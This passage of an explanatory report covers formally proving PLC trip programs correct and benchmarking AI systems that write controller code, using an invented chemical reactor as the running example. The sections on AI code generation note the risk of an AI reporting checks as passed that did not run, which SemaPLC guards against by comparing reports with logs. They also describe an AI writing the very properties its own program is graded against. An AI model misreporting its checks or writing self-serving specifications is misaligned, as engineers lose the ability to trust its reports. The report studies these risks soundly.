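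*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on 60 sets of sensor readings. The models were almost perfect at noticing when one reading exceeded its limit, but they consistently failed to give a precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was still below its own limit. A batch at 85 °C with 40 per cent unreacted is a hazard of this type. The temperature is below the trip setting and the unreacted fraction would be acceptable at 80 °C, but together they give 165, which exceeds the reactor's state limit.

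Both studies used models far behind the best of late 2026, such as GPT-4o, so current models would probably do better. Developers are already giving AI models more of the work. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an open-source platform, instructs AI agents to carry out a HAZOP on every piping diagram of a plant design. Each resulting action must be closed, or left open with an owner and a reason. This rule prevents an agent from dropping a hazard it has found, but it can't reveal hazards the agent missed.

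Researchers have run similar trials with STPA. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, concluded that ChatGPT might be too unreliable to use without human intervention. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses produced by both ChatGPT and Gemini.

Translating a finished requirement into logic is easier, though harder than benchmark scores suggest. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found near-perfect results on existing benchmarks, but those benchmarks didn't test whether the symbols referred to the right things in a new setting. In the reactor, "temperature above 90 °C" could refer to the batch or to the coolant leaving the jacket. A formula that used the wrong sensor would still be grammatical, and a verifier would accept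 it. Most of this research also deals with true-or-false statements. *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes that such work doesn't have to handle physical units, numerical thresholds or time conversions. The reactor's rules involve all three.

In *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz (2026) recorded a small mixing and bottling plant as a knowledge graph, a database of equipment, faults, symptoms and remedies. They used ordinary queries to extract 15 cause-and-effect rows from it. A language model only reworded these rows as explanations and formal rules, with instructions not to invent thresholds or equipment. All the rules were well formed, and none contradicted another. The rules covered all eight faults in the graph, but the engineers had chosen those faults, so the result provides no evidence about faults outside the graph.

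### What people still have to decide

The same gap exists when people do all the work. Chambers describes the list of causes in a HAZOP row as "possibly incomplete", and a formula based on that list will omit any cause the list omits. In one accident in the European Commission's bulletin, an operator apparently filled a reactor with 30 tonnes of a reactive ingredient when the recipe called for 20, and the runaway killed three people. If the invented reactor received a charge that was 50 per cent too strong, the possible temperature rise would be 300 K. With 40 per cent unreacted at 80 °C, the state limit would appear to be met, at exactly 160 °C, when the true figure was 200 °C. Preventing this depends on someone thinking to add a requirement on the raw material.

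Safeguards can be too vague to formalise. For example, "Operator responds to alarm" doesn't specify what the operator does or how soon. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. The cautious approach is to prove the reactor safe without relying on the operator, and to count the operator's response only in the LOPA.

Other choices depend on how much risk people will accept. Chambers set the target of one explosion in ten million years because the blast could reach the public. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (Process Improvement Institute, 2026) stresses that the team has to judge the severity of the consequences correctly before the rest of the analysis can help. The reactor's 20 K margin is a similar judgement. Cutting it to 10 K would allow 45 per cent unreacted at 80 °C instead of 40 per cent, and might let the company feed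 the reactor faster. But it would leave nothing in reserve if the cooling failed at the limit, because the delay before the 90 °C trip could use up the whole 10 K. A verifier can check a controller against either margin, but the company has to choose one and justify it to the people who work beside the tank.

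## How is a programmable logic controller's program proved correct?

Once a company has written its trip requirements as formulas, it can use a verifier to check the PLC program against them. The verifier either proves that a formula holds in every possible run or produces a run in which it fails. This is probably the most mature kind of proof in plant automation, because a PLC program is usually short, rarely changes and runs in a simple repeating cycle.

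### The scan cycle and the programming languages

A PLC repeats a four-step cycle, called a scan, while it is switched on. It copies all the sensor readings into memory, runs the program once from top to bottom, and sends the results to the valves and motors. It then handles communications and resets a watchdog, a timer that detects when a scan has hung. A scan usually takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds, according to *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a paper on a verifier for PLC programs.

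The readings stay fixed during a scan, so a scan behaves like a mathematical function that turns the readings and stored values into outputs and new stored values. The valves receive only the final outputs, so the order of the program's lines can decide whether a valve opens. If one line sets a variable to true and the next sets it back to false, the equipment never receives the first value.

The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines the languages used to program PLCs. Ladder diagrams look like the relay wiring that PLCs replaced. Each horizontal rung has contacts, which test variables, and ends in a coil, which sets one. Dantas and colleagues estimate that ladder diagrams make up over 60 per cent of installed programs in North American and Japanese manufacturing. Function block diagrams connect boxes with wires, structured text resembles the language Pascal, and sequential function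 charts describe steps and the conditions for moving between them. A fifth language, instruction list, resembled assembly code, and the 2025 edition of the standard dropped it.

*ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) points out that the standard does not define exactly how a scan reads its inputs and writes its outputs. Verifiers therefore have to assume that a scan works as it does in common PLC software, the first of several assumptions behind a proof.

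### A trip program with a mistake in it

The invented reactor needs a trip that closes the feed valve above 90 °C and keeps it closed until an operator resets it. A cause-and-effect matrix might supply the first half of that requirement and a footnote the second. In structured text, a programmer might write:

```
IF hot   THEN trip := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF reset THEN trip := FALSE; END_IF;
feed := request AND NOT trip;
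```

Here *hot* means the measured batch temperature is above 90 °C, *reset* means someone is pressing the reset button, and *request* means the recipe calls for reagent. The PLC stores *trip* from one scan to the next. Whenever *hot* is true at the end of a scan, *feed* must be false.

Three inputs and one stored value give 16 combinations, and the program meets the requirement in 14 of them. It fails when all three inputs are true, whatever the stored value of *trip*. A verifier would return this run of a single scan as a counterexample:

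| Step | *trip* | *feed* |
|---|---|---|
| Scan starts with *hot*, *reset* and *request* all true | false | false |
| First line: high temperature sets the trip | true | false |
| Second line: the reset clears it | false | false |
| Third line: the feed opens | false | true |

An operator who holds down the reset button can therefore feed reagent into an overheated reactor. An ordinary test might miss this, because the program works correctly if the tester heats the batch, sees the feed stop, lets the batch cool and then presses reset.

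Each line also matches a reasonable requirement. High temperature sets the trip and the reset button clears it, but the requirements don't specify which has priority when both happen at once. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give a nearly identical case as an example of an incomplete requirement. Incomplete requirements are the most common type of discrepancy that CERN has found when verifying PLC projects.

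The same kind of mistake occurs in real products. Dantas and colleagues analysed a stairwell-light program that ships with a commercial PLC board. Pressing a button sets a variable that should keep the light on. The next coil in the diagram then reads the variable's new value and clears the variable within the same scan, so the button can never turn on the light, though this isn't obvious from the diagram.

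The repair for the reactor is to swap the first two lines, so that high temperature has the last word:

```
IF reset THEN trip := FALSE; END_IF;
IF hot   THEN trip := TRUE;  END_IF;
feed := request AND NOT trip;
```

### From one scan to every scan

Model checking automatically explores every state a system can reach. A person could check 16 combinations by hand. But if the program read the temperature as a 16-bit number instead of a true-or-false value, it would have 524,288 combinations, and each timer or counter could multiply that total by tens of thousands. Specialists call this growth state-space explosion.

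Some model checkers handle large sets of states by storing them as compact graphs called binary decision diagrams (BDDs). Others use a solver that treats the temperature as an unknown, as in algebra, and searches for a value that violates the requirement. The trip program responds the same way to every temperature above 90 °C, so the solver doesn't need to try them one by one.

Bounded model checking applies such a solver to a limited number of scans, *k*. The verifier joins *k* copies of the program end to end, passing stored values from each scan to the next, and checks whether any sequence of inputs breaks the requirement. This is a good way to find mistakes, and it would find the one in the original trip program at *k* = 1. But a program that passes for *k* scans may still fail later. At 50 milliseconds per scan, an eight-hour shift contains 576,000 scans, far too many to join together.

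A method called *k*-induction can cover all of them. It has two parts:

- **Base case:** the requirement holds for the first *k* scans after the PLC starts.
- **Inductive step:** if the requirement holds for any *k* scans in a row, starting from any stored values at all, it also holds for the next scan.

For the repaired trip program, *k* = 1 is enough. The base case is the first scan. If *hot* is true, the second line sets *trip* to true after any reset has taken effect, and the third line then makes *feed* false. The inductive step covers any later scan. If *hot* is true, the second line sets *trip* to true whatever its stored value, and *feed* is again false. If *hot* is false, the requirement does not apply. The feed is therefore closed on every scan in which the reactor is hot, for as long as the PLC runs this program.

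The second half of the requirement is harder, because it depends on what happened earlier. To express it, the verifier adds a bookkeeping variable, *locked*, which becomes true when the batch is hot and stays true until someone presses reset after the batch has cooled:

*locked* := *hot* OR (*locked* AND NOT *reset*).

The requirement is that *feed* is false whenever *locked* is true. The program satisfies this, but the inductive step fails because it has to work from any stored values, including *locked* true and *trip* false, a combination that never arises in a real run. From that state, the requirement would hold for *k* scans if nobody requested feed, then fail as soon as a request arrived. Making *k* larger doesn't help, because the request can always come one scan later.

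The proof needs an extra fact, called an invariant. Here, the invariant is that *trip* is true whenever *locked* is true. Both variables are false at the start. High temperature sets both, and a reset clears both unless the batch is still hot, so the invariant holds after every scan. The third line then keeps the feed closed. The invariant also serves as a certificate that anyone can check against all 32 combinations of the three inputs and two stored values.

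Neither proof assumes anything about *request*. It could come from an operator, an MPC controller or a neural network, and the feed would still stay closed while the measured temperature was too high. A few proved lines can therefore protect a plant from an unverified controller, provided that the controller can't alter *trip* or the PLC program.

However, the repaired program can reopen the feed by itself. If the reset button sticks or somebody tapes it down, the trip clears as soon as the batch cools to 90 °C, and the feed reopens. The program still meets both requirements, because a stuck button counts as a reset under them. A better program would respond only in the scan where *reset* changes from false to true.

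### PLCverif and the accelerator at GSI

CERN began using its own verification tool, PLCverif, in 2019 and released it as open source the following year. According to *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022), model checking had been kept out of ordinary PLC work because engineers found the mathematical models difficult to write and many real programs had too many states to explore.

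PLCverif translates the program into a model automatically and removes the parts that cannot affect the requirement. The engineer states the requirement as a condition in the code, or by filling in the blanks in a template sentence. For the reactor, the sentence might be "If *hot* is true at the end of the PLC cycle, then *feed* is false at the end of the same cycle." PLCverif then runs one of several existing model checkers. If the checker finds a counterexample, PLCverif can export the input values so that the engineer can replay the failure in a simulator or on a real PLC.

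The personnel access system at FAIR, GSI's new accelerator facility, keeps people out of areas with particle beams. Its program has too many possible configurations for GSI to have tested them all. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe how engineers at GSI wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program, and another team at CERN verified it. This separation makes it less likely that the program and its formal requirement contain the same misunderstanding. When the program didn't match the requirement, the verification team told GSI's engineers, who worked with the programmers to find the cause. The teams repeated this until they had corrected the discrepancies.

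The program also used library functions whose code Siemens, the PLC manufacturer, keeps secret. One of them monitors a feedback signal from the equipment. If the signal stays wrong for longer than a set time, the function raises an error, which remains until someone acknowledges it. The verification team had to build its own version, as follows:

1. They read the documentation and ran the real function in Siemens's simulator.
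2. They recorded the inputs and outputs, cycle by cycle, in a timing diagram.
3. A script turned the diagram into a list of conditions.
4. They wrote a replacement in ordinary PLC code and used PLCverif to check it against the conditions.
5. They repeated the process until the documentation, diagrams and replacement agreed.

For the feedback function, this took about 100 lines of code and six sets of 25 cycles. The method is sensible, but part of the final proof then depends on testing. If the Siemens function behaves differently in a situation that nobody simulated, the replacement, and therefore the proof, may be wrong.

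Checking modules one at a time can also produce counterexamples that can't occur in the full program. Suppose a reactor's recipe module never requests feed while the stirrer is stopped. An engineer who verifies the valve module alone may still get a counterexample containing that request. The engineer can either assume the recipe module's behaviour and prove that assumption separately, or make the valve module safe for every possible request. The second choice is better for a reactor that may later get an AI controller, because the proof will still hold after the change.

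Lopez-Miguel and colleagues believe this was the first time one organisation had trusted another to verify a complete, real, safety-critical PLC project. The result is good evidence that the method works on serious programs. The verification also required considerable expertise, which GSI obtained from CERN instead of training its own staff.

### ESBMC-PLC and unbounded proofs for ladder diagrams

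PLCverif reads Siemens's text-based languages, so an engineer with a ladder diagram has to translate it first. Its default model checker performs only bounded checks. For an unbounded proof, the engineer can use nuXmv, which can store states as binary decision diagrams.

Researchers in Manchester and Brazil spent 2026 building an alternative. They added a ladder-diagram reader to ESBMC, an existing model checker that uses a solver and *k*-induction. In June, Dantas and colleagues compared it with nuXmv on four programs, each in a correct and a faulty version:

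| Program | Timer or counter variables | ESBMC-PLC+ | nuXmv with BDDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 0 | 0.04–0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| Bottle filling | 2 | 0.04–0.20 s | 86 s |
| Elevator | 2 | 0.04–0.19 s | 86–88 s |
| Traffic light | 8 | 0.01–0.19 s | No result in 120 s |

The paper summarises this as a speedup of 400 to 2,000 times on programs with timers. That range comes from only four runs, on the bottle-filling and elevator programs. There was no real difference in speed on the tank program, which has no timers.

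A larger comparison in October makes the advantage look less general. The later *ESBMC-PLC* paper reports running PLCverif with NuSMV, the predecessor of nuXmv, on 207 program versions, after converting them into a form it could read. Every run took at most 2 seconds, including those on ten versions with timers, and every verdict agreed with ESBMC-PLC's. This doesn't contradict the June result, which came from different programs, but it suggests that the speed of a BDD-based checker depends heavily on the program and on how a tool prepares it.

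The October benchmark contained 241 program versions. ESBMC-PLC proved 127 of them safe, found violations in 90, and rejected 17 that used unsupported features. It also gave safe verdicts for the other seven, but the researchers did not count these because of arithmetic overflow. None of its verdicts contradicted the final labels. However, the researchers had written 217 of the 241 versions themselves, and only 13 of the 127 proofs involved timers or counters.

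ESBMC's version of the inductive step proves a requirement only if a single scan preserves it from every possible starting state, which limits what it can prove about the reactor. In tests on programs with two counters that count the same pulses and should always agree, ESBMC-PLC found deliberate faults but could not prove the correct programs. PLCverif with NuSMV proved them all, because it works out which states the program can reach. ESBMC-PLC could prove that the feed stays closed while the batch is hot. But the reactor's latch has the same structure as the two counters, so ESBMC-PLC would probably return "unknown" for it until someone supplied the invariant.

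Timers raise a similar problem. With a fixed 10-millisecond scan, bounded checking took 32 seconds to show that no run of up to 201 scans broke a 2-second deadline. When the scan could take anywhere from 10 to 30 milliseconds, the check timed out after nine scans. Adding invariants that relate the timer to the time already elapsed let *k*-induction prove exact deadlines for single timers in under 0.2 seconds. Programs in which one timer starts another still need the slower bounded checking.

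### Does the verifier check the program that runs?

A verifier first translates the PLC program into its internal language. A mistake in this translation can make the verifier prove something about a different program, and nothing in the result would reveal the error.

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *K-ESBMC*, tested for such mistakes by writing a separate, executable definition of what each ladder-diagram element does. They ran 13 benchmark programs through it and compared the outcomes with ESBMC's. The two agreed on ten, and ESBMC's handling of timers caused all three disagreements. The researchers confirmed this by running the timer code from OpenPLC, a widely used open-source PLC system.

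One of the errors was dangerous. The stairwell program has a timer that keeps the light on after someone has passed, but ESBMC ignored the timer and wrongly certified that the light was on only while the motion sensor or a button was active. The other two errors were false alarms that all four phases of a traffic light were active at once. The speed comparison a month earlier also included a faulty traffic-light program, so its fastest result, a violation found in 0.014 seconds, may have been a false alarm too.

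By October the researchers had listed 17 defects from the tool's development, six of which could have led it to report a false statement as proved. They had either fixed each of the six or made the tool reject the affected programs. They also proved on paper that, under stated conditions, one pass through the translated program matches one scan of the original.

The tool can now also check individual translations. It compares each one with the C code that MATIEC, an independent open-source compiler, produces from the same diagram, using a solver to determine whether any inputs and stored values could make the two versions differ after one scan. It then deliberately flips an output and repeats the comparison to confirm that the check can detect a difference. The researchers collected 413 ladder programs from public GitHub projects, of which the tool could read 115. It completed the check on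 104 and found no differences. But the check would miss a mistake common to MATIEC and the verifier, or one that appears only after several scans.

ESBMC's users have to trust the model checker itself. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a stronger arrangement, in which a small, trusted program checks a certificate. Agreement with PLCverif, which uses different methods, supports ESBMC's result but doesn't prove it.

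A proof that holds for one processor can also fail on another. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-Arduino*, studied a tank alarm that sounds at 80 per cent. Its program converts a sensor reading between 0 and 1,023 into a percentage, starting by multiplying the reading by 100. ESBMC proved the alarm correct for a processor with 32-bit numbers. On a cheap 16-bit board, the largest number is 32,767, and a reading of 898 gives 89,800, which wraps round to 24,264. The program then calculates that a tank 88 per cent full is only 23 per cent full, so the alarm does not sound.

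A verifier set to use 16-bit numbers also needs limits on the input values the board can produce, to avoid raising many false alarms. When the researchers checked 123 existing programs without those limits, they found no real defects and got false alarms on 54 programs, because the verifier included sensor readings such as −32,764 that the hardware can't produce. Limiting each input to its real range removed the false alarms on all 54. Defects of this kind therefore seem to be rare, though the researchers did not run the programs on physical boards.

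### What the proof leaves out

The proof of the repaired trip program shows that the variable *feed* is false whenever the variable *hot* is true. If the thermometer sticks at 80 °C, *hot* stays false while the batch overheats, and the proof remains valid. If the feed valve jams open, reagent keeps flowing even when *feed* is false. Even if the thermometer and valve both work, the reagent already in the tank may cause a runaway reaction.

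The manufacturer's compiler is another gap. It turns the program into machine code, and a compiler error could undo the engineer's swap of the two lines. The proof must also account for any other program on the network that can write to *trip*. ESBMC-PLC treats shared variables as unpredictable by default, but the engineer can declare that nothing else changes them, and a wrong declaration invalidates the proof.

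Proofs about timing depend on assumptions about how long each of the PLC's scans takes. The researchers proved that one timer would respond within 50 milliseconds if each scan took 10 milliseconds. When they let a single scan take 40 milliseconds, the response took 80 milliseconds. This would hardly matter for the reactor, which can tolerate a delay of seconds, but it could matter for a machine press.

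Finally, the requirement may not cover the danger. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3*, examined two public collections of sabotaged PLC programs, mostly for controlling water tanks. They first considered checking that the valves could never open in a dangerous combination, but every sabotaged program would have passed. The attackers had left the valve logic alone and added an endless loop that hangs the PLC when a sensor reaches a certain value. The right requirement was that every scan finishes. In the reactor example, a hung PLC might leave the feed valve open, and the formula about *hot* and *feed* would not detect this because it applies only at the end of a scan.

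### How far industry uses these tools

Proofs of controller programs are best documented at large research facilities. CERN has verified its own safety programs and GSI's, along with parts of the control software for ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also cite applications in the Finnish nuclear industry. These organisations have unusually severe hazards, specialist staff and long project schedules. A typical chemical company may have similar hazards, but it lacks the staff and the long schedules, and none of the cases described here comes from a chemical plant.

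Limited language support is one practical barrier. In 2022 PLCverif covered 55 per cent of the instructions in one of Siemens's text languages for its newer PLCs and 25 per cent in the other, although the second figure doesn't count basic arithmetic and logic instructions. CERN has since added more functions, and the tool covers most of what CERN's own programs need. ESBMC-PLC rejected 72 per cent of the GitHub programs. Most of the GitHub programs were teaching or hobby projects, and those that passed the translation check had a median of six contacts, coils and blocks. The researchers had no programs exported from commercial systems.

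The field has also lacked a common way to measure progress. Before the 2026 benchmark suite, developers mostly tested their tools on private collections of programs, and no shared collection combined ladder diagrams with formal requirements and expected verdicts.

These barriers are low for a program as small as the reactor's trip. An engineer could write the requirement in an afternoon and find out in seconds whether the program meets it, even if an AI system wrote the program. A whole plant's control software is much harder to prove correct because it has secret library functions, interacting modules and thousands of variables. It therefore makes sense to start with the short programs that a controller's requests must pass through to reach the valves.

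## Can AI write controller programs that come with proofs?

AI models can write short PLC programs, and a verifier can check them as it checks human-written programs. Since 2024, several research groups have automated these two steps in a loop. But so far, the loops often deliver a program without a proof, or with a proof of a property that the AI wrote itself.

### The generate, check and repair loop

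The loop starts with a written requirement, such as "close the feed valve above 90 °C and keep it closed until an operator resets the trip". A language model writes a program, usually in structured text. If the program doesn't compile, the model receives the error message and revises the program. Once it compiles, it goes through test runs, a model checker or both, and the model receives any failures from those too. The loop ends when the program passes or the budget runs out.

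A pass means something different at each stage. The faulty trip program for the invented reactor, in which the reset button overrides a high temperature, would get through most of them:

| Check | What a pass establishes | Result for the faulty trip program |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The code is valid and uses its inputs and outputs correctly | Passes |
| Test runs | The outputs were right in the runs tried | Passes, unless a test holds down reset while the batch is hot |
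| Simulated plant | The equipment did its job safely under the conditions tried | Passes, unless the simulation includes that same situation |
| Model checking | The stated property holds for every possible input | Fails, with a counterexample |

### From LLM4PLC to SemaPLC

In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) described what they believed was the first such loop, which combined a grammar checker, a compiler and the model checker nuXmv with optional comments from an engineer. It raised the share of successful programs from 47 to 72 per cent and experts' average rating of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, since the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Code Llama. In *Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs*, Zhang and de Sousa (2024) objected that researchers had concentrated on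 structured text and overlooked the graphical languages, which still have the most users.

*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among AI agents that look up examples, plan, write code, debug it and validate it. The agents also turn the requirement into formal properties, and a model checker checks the code against them. Engineers don't have to write the formulas themselves, but AI then writes both the program and the properties it has to satisfy.

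Each manufacturer has its own dialect of structured text. *AutoPLC* (2024) reports that only 27 per cent of the programs Claude 3.5 wrote for Siemens's platform compiled, and 58 per cent of those for CODESYS, a rival platform. The AutoPLC system gives the model examples and functions from the right manufacturer, along with the compiler's error messages. More than 90 per cent of its programs then compiled, at an average cost of 13 cents per task. On a separate set of 23 tasks with formal properties, 78 per cent passed verification.

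These three systems mostly write single blocks of code. Spec2Control, by Heiko Koziolek and colleagues, is closer to real engineering work. It starts from engineers' written descriptions of how a section of a plant should behave, and its multi-plant evaluation drew on ten industrial plants. However, *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the checks that Spec2Control's evaluation reported, and running the generated programs is not among them.

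In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the ten plant descriptions into 65 tasks in which new code has to work inside an existing project. Their system, which they built at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, reviews each program against a checklist, compiles it and runs it with forced inputs. Any edit cancels all earlier passes, because a repair can break something that used to work. The system also compares each pass the AI reports with the log of what ran.

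One task, from a coking refinery, required a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter was faulty. SemaPLC's draft compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. A test run that forced low flow exposed the mistake, and the model corrected it.

Across seven language models, SemaPLC's programs scored an average of 52.2 out of 100 for matching the outputs of a hidden reference program, against 31.4 for the best rival system. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the seven models, the gap was much smaller, at 65.4 against 63.6. This suggests that better models gain less from SemaPLC.

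SemaPLC's loop does not prove programs correct. The researchers used a model checker only afterwards, to grade programs for 117 smaller tasks from the Agents4PLC benchmark, and 72.6 per cent passed. A program passed if it satisfied at least 80 per cent of its properties, a threshold they took from Agents4PLC. A reactor program that satisfied four of its five properties could therefore pass while leaving the feed valve open above 90 °C. The grading was also too harsh in places, because it counted a property as failed whenever the model checker returned no verdict. In a wider set of SemaPLC's programs, the model checker returned no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers.

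Companies may find such tools worth using anyway. According to internal project reports from Midea and KUKA, PLC development time fell by an average of 45 per cent.

### Why the final output is not enough

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a program that compiles also behaves correctly. Its benchmark, CycleBench, came out in October 2026 and contains 301 tasks, each with a hidden reference program. CycleBench feeds the same inputs to the generated program and the reference, and compares every output after every scan.

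Eight models attempted each task directly and with adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC. The adaptations left out formal verification, so the results don't measure its effect. Of the 9,632 attempts, 83.99 per cent compiled, but only 72.07 per cent matched the reference program on every scan, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong. When the models worked directly, the success rate fell from 87 per cent for reference programs of at most 20 lines to 49 per cent for those of more than 80.

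Many of the errors were temporary. One task was a shift register, a row of four stored bits that all move along one place when a new bit arrives. If the bits are 1111 and a 0 arrives, the result should be 0111. A program by GPT-4o updated the bits in the wrong order, so the new 0 overwrote all four in turn, giving 0000. Two scans later, a reset set the bits to 0000 in both the faulty program and the correct one, so a test of only the final output would have missed the error.

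Chen and colleagues examined 157 faulty programs from five of the models. Checking only the last scan of each run would have missed 98 of them, or 62 per cent. Checking every fifth scan, plus the first and last, would have missed 34. The reactor's recipe closes the feed valve at the end of every batch, so a check made only then would pass a program that had earlier fed reagent into an overheated tank.

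An error in a single scan may be harmless if the valve takes seconds to move, but it can have much longer-lasting effects if it clears a stored trip. Scan-by-scan comparison catches both kinds of error, but only for the inputs tested, and half of the tasks had 15 scans or fewer.

### Programs that have to move something

A program can issue a sensible sequence of commands and still fail because the equipment hasn't finished one step before the next begins. Kim and colleagues give the example of a program that tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift goes up without the part.

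PLCWorld, released in October 2026, tests for such failures by connecting each program to a simulated plant. After every scan, the simulator moves the equipment, calculates the new sensor readings and passes them back to the program. The 100 tasks all involve positioning machinery or handling parts. Each task runs under several conditions, such as different starting positions or response times, for a total of 473 task-condition pairs. The benchmark records separately whether the program finished the task and whether it broke a safety rule.

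Easy tasks involve one function, and medium tasks involve several functions of the same job. In hard tasks, independent jobs share equipment or space, much as two reactors might share a cooling supply. GPT-5.5 wrote each program in one attempt, without tools or feedback, and succeeded in 83.96 per cent of easy cases, 84.09 per cent of medium cases and 24.51 per cent of hard ones. Sharing may not explain the whole drop, because hard tasks also have many more signals. The hard positioning tasks average 128 inputs and outputs, compared with nine for the easy ones.

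GPT-5.5's programs also broke safety rules more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. Of the programs that ran on hard tasks, 32 per cent in the handling cases and 65 per cent in the positioning cases broke at least one safety rule, compared with zero and under 2 per cent on easy tasks.

Kim and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 the help of four generate-and-check systems, and compared the results with one of its unaided runs:

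| Method | Cases completed | Last recorded check | Tasks passing that check, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 61.1% | None | – |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% | Compilation | 94 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | Model checking of a plan | 1 |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | Compilation and test runs | 89 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | Model checking of the program | 11 |

None of the differences from the unaided run is statistically clear, and no system helped consistently across the task groups. These results don't show whether proofs help, because the systems produced hardly any. Agents4PLC's model checker ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks. LLM4PLC tried to verify the AI's plan rather than the finished program, and succeeded only once.

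Agents4PLC produced few verdicts. Programs that passed their properties completed 37 of 40 cases, and programs from the 14 tasks where the model checker had found violations completed 49 of 53, about 92% in both groups. Neither group broke a safety rule. This suggests that some of the violated properties were wrong and the programs were right, but it is weak evidence because the groups contained different tasks.

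### When the program and its properties share a mistake

In one easy task, a gripper has to release a part onto a receiver. The sensor signal X22 turns on once the receiver has the part. Agents4PLC treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready for the part, so its program waited for X22 before opening the gripper.

The AI-written properties contained the same misreading. One required X22 to be on whenever the program commanded the gripper to open before the task was complete. The program satisfied this property, and the model checker passed it. In the simulated plant, X22 could come on only after the gripper had released the part, so the gripper held the part for all 1,600 scans under all three test conditions.

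The verifier had no model of the plant and allowed the signal X22 to turn on at any time. This is cautious for a safety property, because the proof then covers every possible sensor reading, including faulty ones. But it is too permissive for checking whether a task can finish, because it includes runs in which X22 turns on without the part being released. Ruling out those runs requires a world model that connects X22 to the release of the part, and a property that the part eventually reaches the receiver.

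This mistake only stopped production, but a similar one could be dangerous. Suppose one of the reactor's signals means that the PLC has sent the stirrer a start command, and an AI takes it to mean that the stirrer is turning. The AI writes a program that opens the feed when the signal is on, and a property that the feed never opens when the signal is off. The proof succeeds, but reagent can still flow into the tank when the stirrer isn't turning.

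### How far the scores can be trusted

Kim and colleagues haven't compared PLCWorld's simulator with measurements from physical equipment, and it leaves out contact forces and bending. None of the tasks involves a chemical reaction. The tasks draw on 2,201 confidential files from real automation projects, so outsiders can't check how representative they are.

Kim and colleagues also tested adapted versions of the four systems, with capped budgets. They had to rebuild Agents4PLC from its published description, and they gave its model checker 120 seconds for each attempt to verify a program. A modestly longer time limit might not have changed much. When they reran 63 of LLM4PLC's timed-out checks with 300 seconds each, 61 timed out again.

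AI could exceed these scores. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o completed 2 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 completed 63 per cent over three runs, and developers had released stronger models than GPT-5.5 by December 2026. An engineer would also let the model run its program in the simulator and try again, which the benchmark did not allow.

Research on a related task suggests that AI agents can write controller code when they have enough evidence of what it should do. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude to reconstruct PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs. With at most three checks each, the agents reproduced the recording exactly for 43 of 47 programs. Most of the remaining errors were in parts of the program that the recording had never exercised. For 31 programs with such errors, Chang and Khan added a recording designed to reach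 those parts, and average agreement on new inputs rose from 80 to 98 per cent.

### Who should write the specification?

Asking the same AI model to write the program and the specification in separate sessions doesn't make them independent. Chen and colleagues tried something close to this with a system called CycleGen, which writes its tests before it writes any code. In a small trial, they ran 138 of these test suites on the correct reference programs, and the reference program passed every test in only 75 of them. Using the tests to choose among several candidate programs still raised the success rate from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent, but a test suite that often rejects correct programs is a poor basis for a guarantee.

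Someone who knows the equipment should therefore write the safety properties, or at least approve each one, using the hazard study rather than the AI's program. GSI and CERN separated the same roles among human teams. The equipment expert also needs to define what each signal physically means.

People make mistakes in specifications as well. PLC engineers reviewed the 117 tasks from the Agents4PLC benchmark for Tu and colleagues and found defects in the properties or other pass criteria of 43 tasks. Later corrections fixed contradictions, wrong constants and tautologies (statements that every program satisfies).

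One remedy is to test the specification on deliberately faulty programs. Kim and colleagues wrote 542 of them to confirm that PLCWorld's rules would catch the faults. For the reactor, an engineer could restore the faulty order of the two lines in the repaired trip program and check that the verifier rejects the program. The engineer should also add a property requiring the feed to open when the batch is warm, the stirrer is turning and no trip is active. Without it, a program that never feeds the reactor would pass every check.

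An independent specification can also expose errors in programs that people wrote. The benchmark programs that Chang and Khan used came with 275 rules from their authors, and the original programs broke two of them. One program let a user set the "high-high" limit, normally the more serious of two thresholds, below the "high" limit. The same flaw in the reactor's program would let someone set the 90 °C trip below the 85 °C alarm, and the feed would then stop before the operator had a warning.

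Engineers can write these properties by hand because the reactor's trips need only a handful of formulas, however long the recipe program becomes. An AI system can draft the recipe and the trip logic and suggest properties the engineers missed, but the engineers decide which formulas the trip logic must satisfy.

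## Can mathematics prove that a reactor will not run away?

Mathematics can prove that some reactors will not run away, provided the model includes every reaction that might release heat. A correct trip program closes the feed valve at the right moment, but the reagent already in the tank keeps reacting. To prove that the batch then stays below 180 °C, a verifier needs equations for the chemistry and the cooling.

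### The reactor's equations

Two quantities in the invented reactor change continuously: the batch temperature *T* and the unreacted fraction of the charge *u*. Four hours of feeding at 350 kW release 1,400 kWh. That much heat would warm the batch by 200 K, so the batch absorbs 7 kWh for each kelvin. With time in hours, the heat balance is

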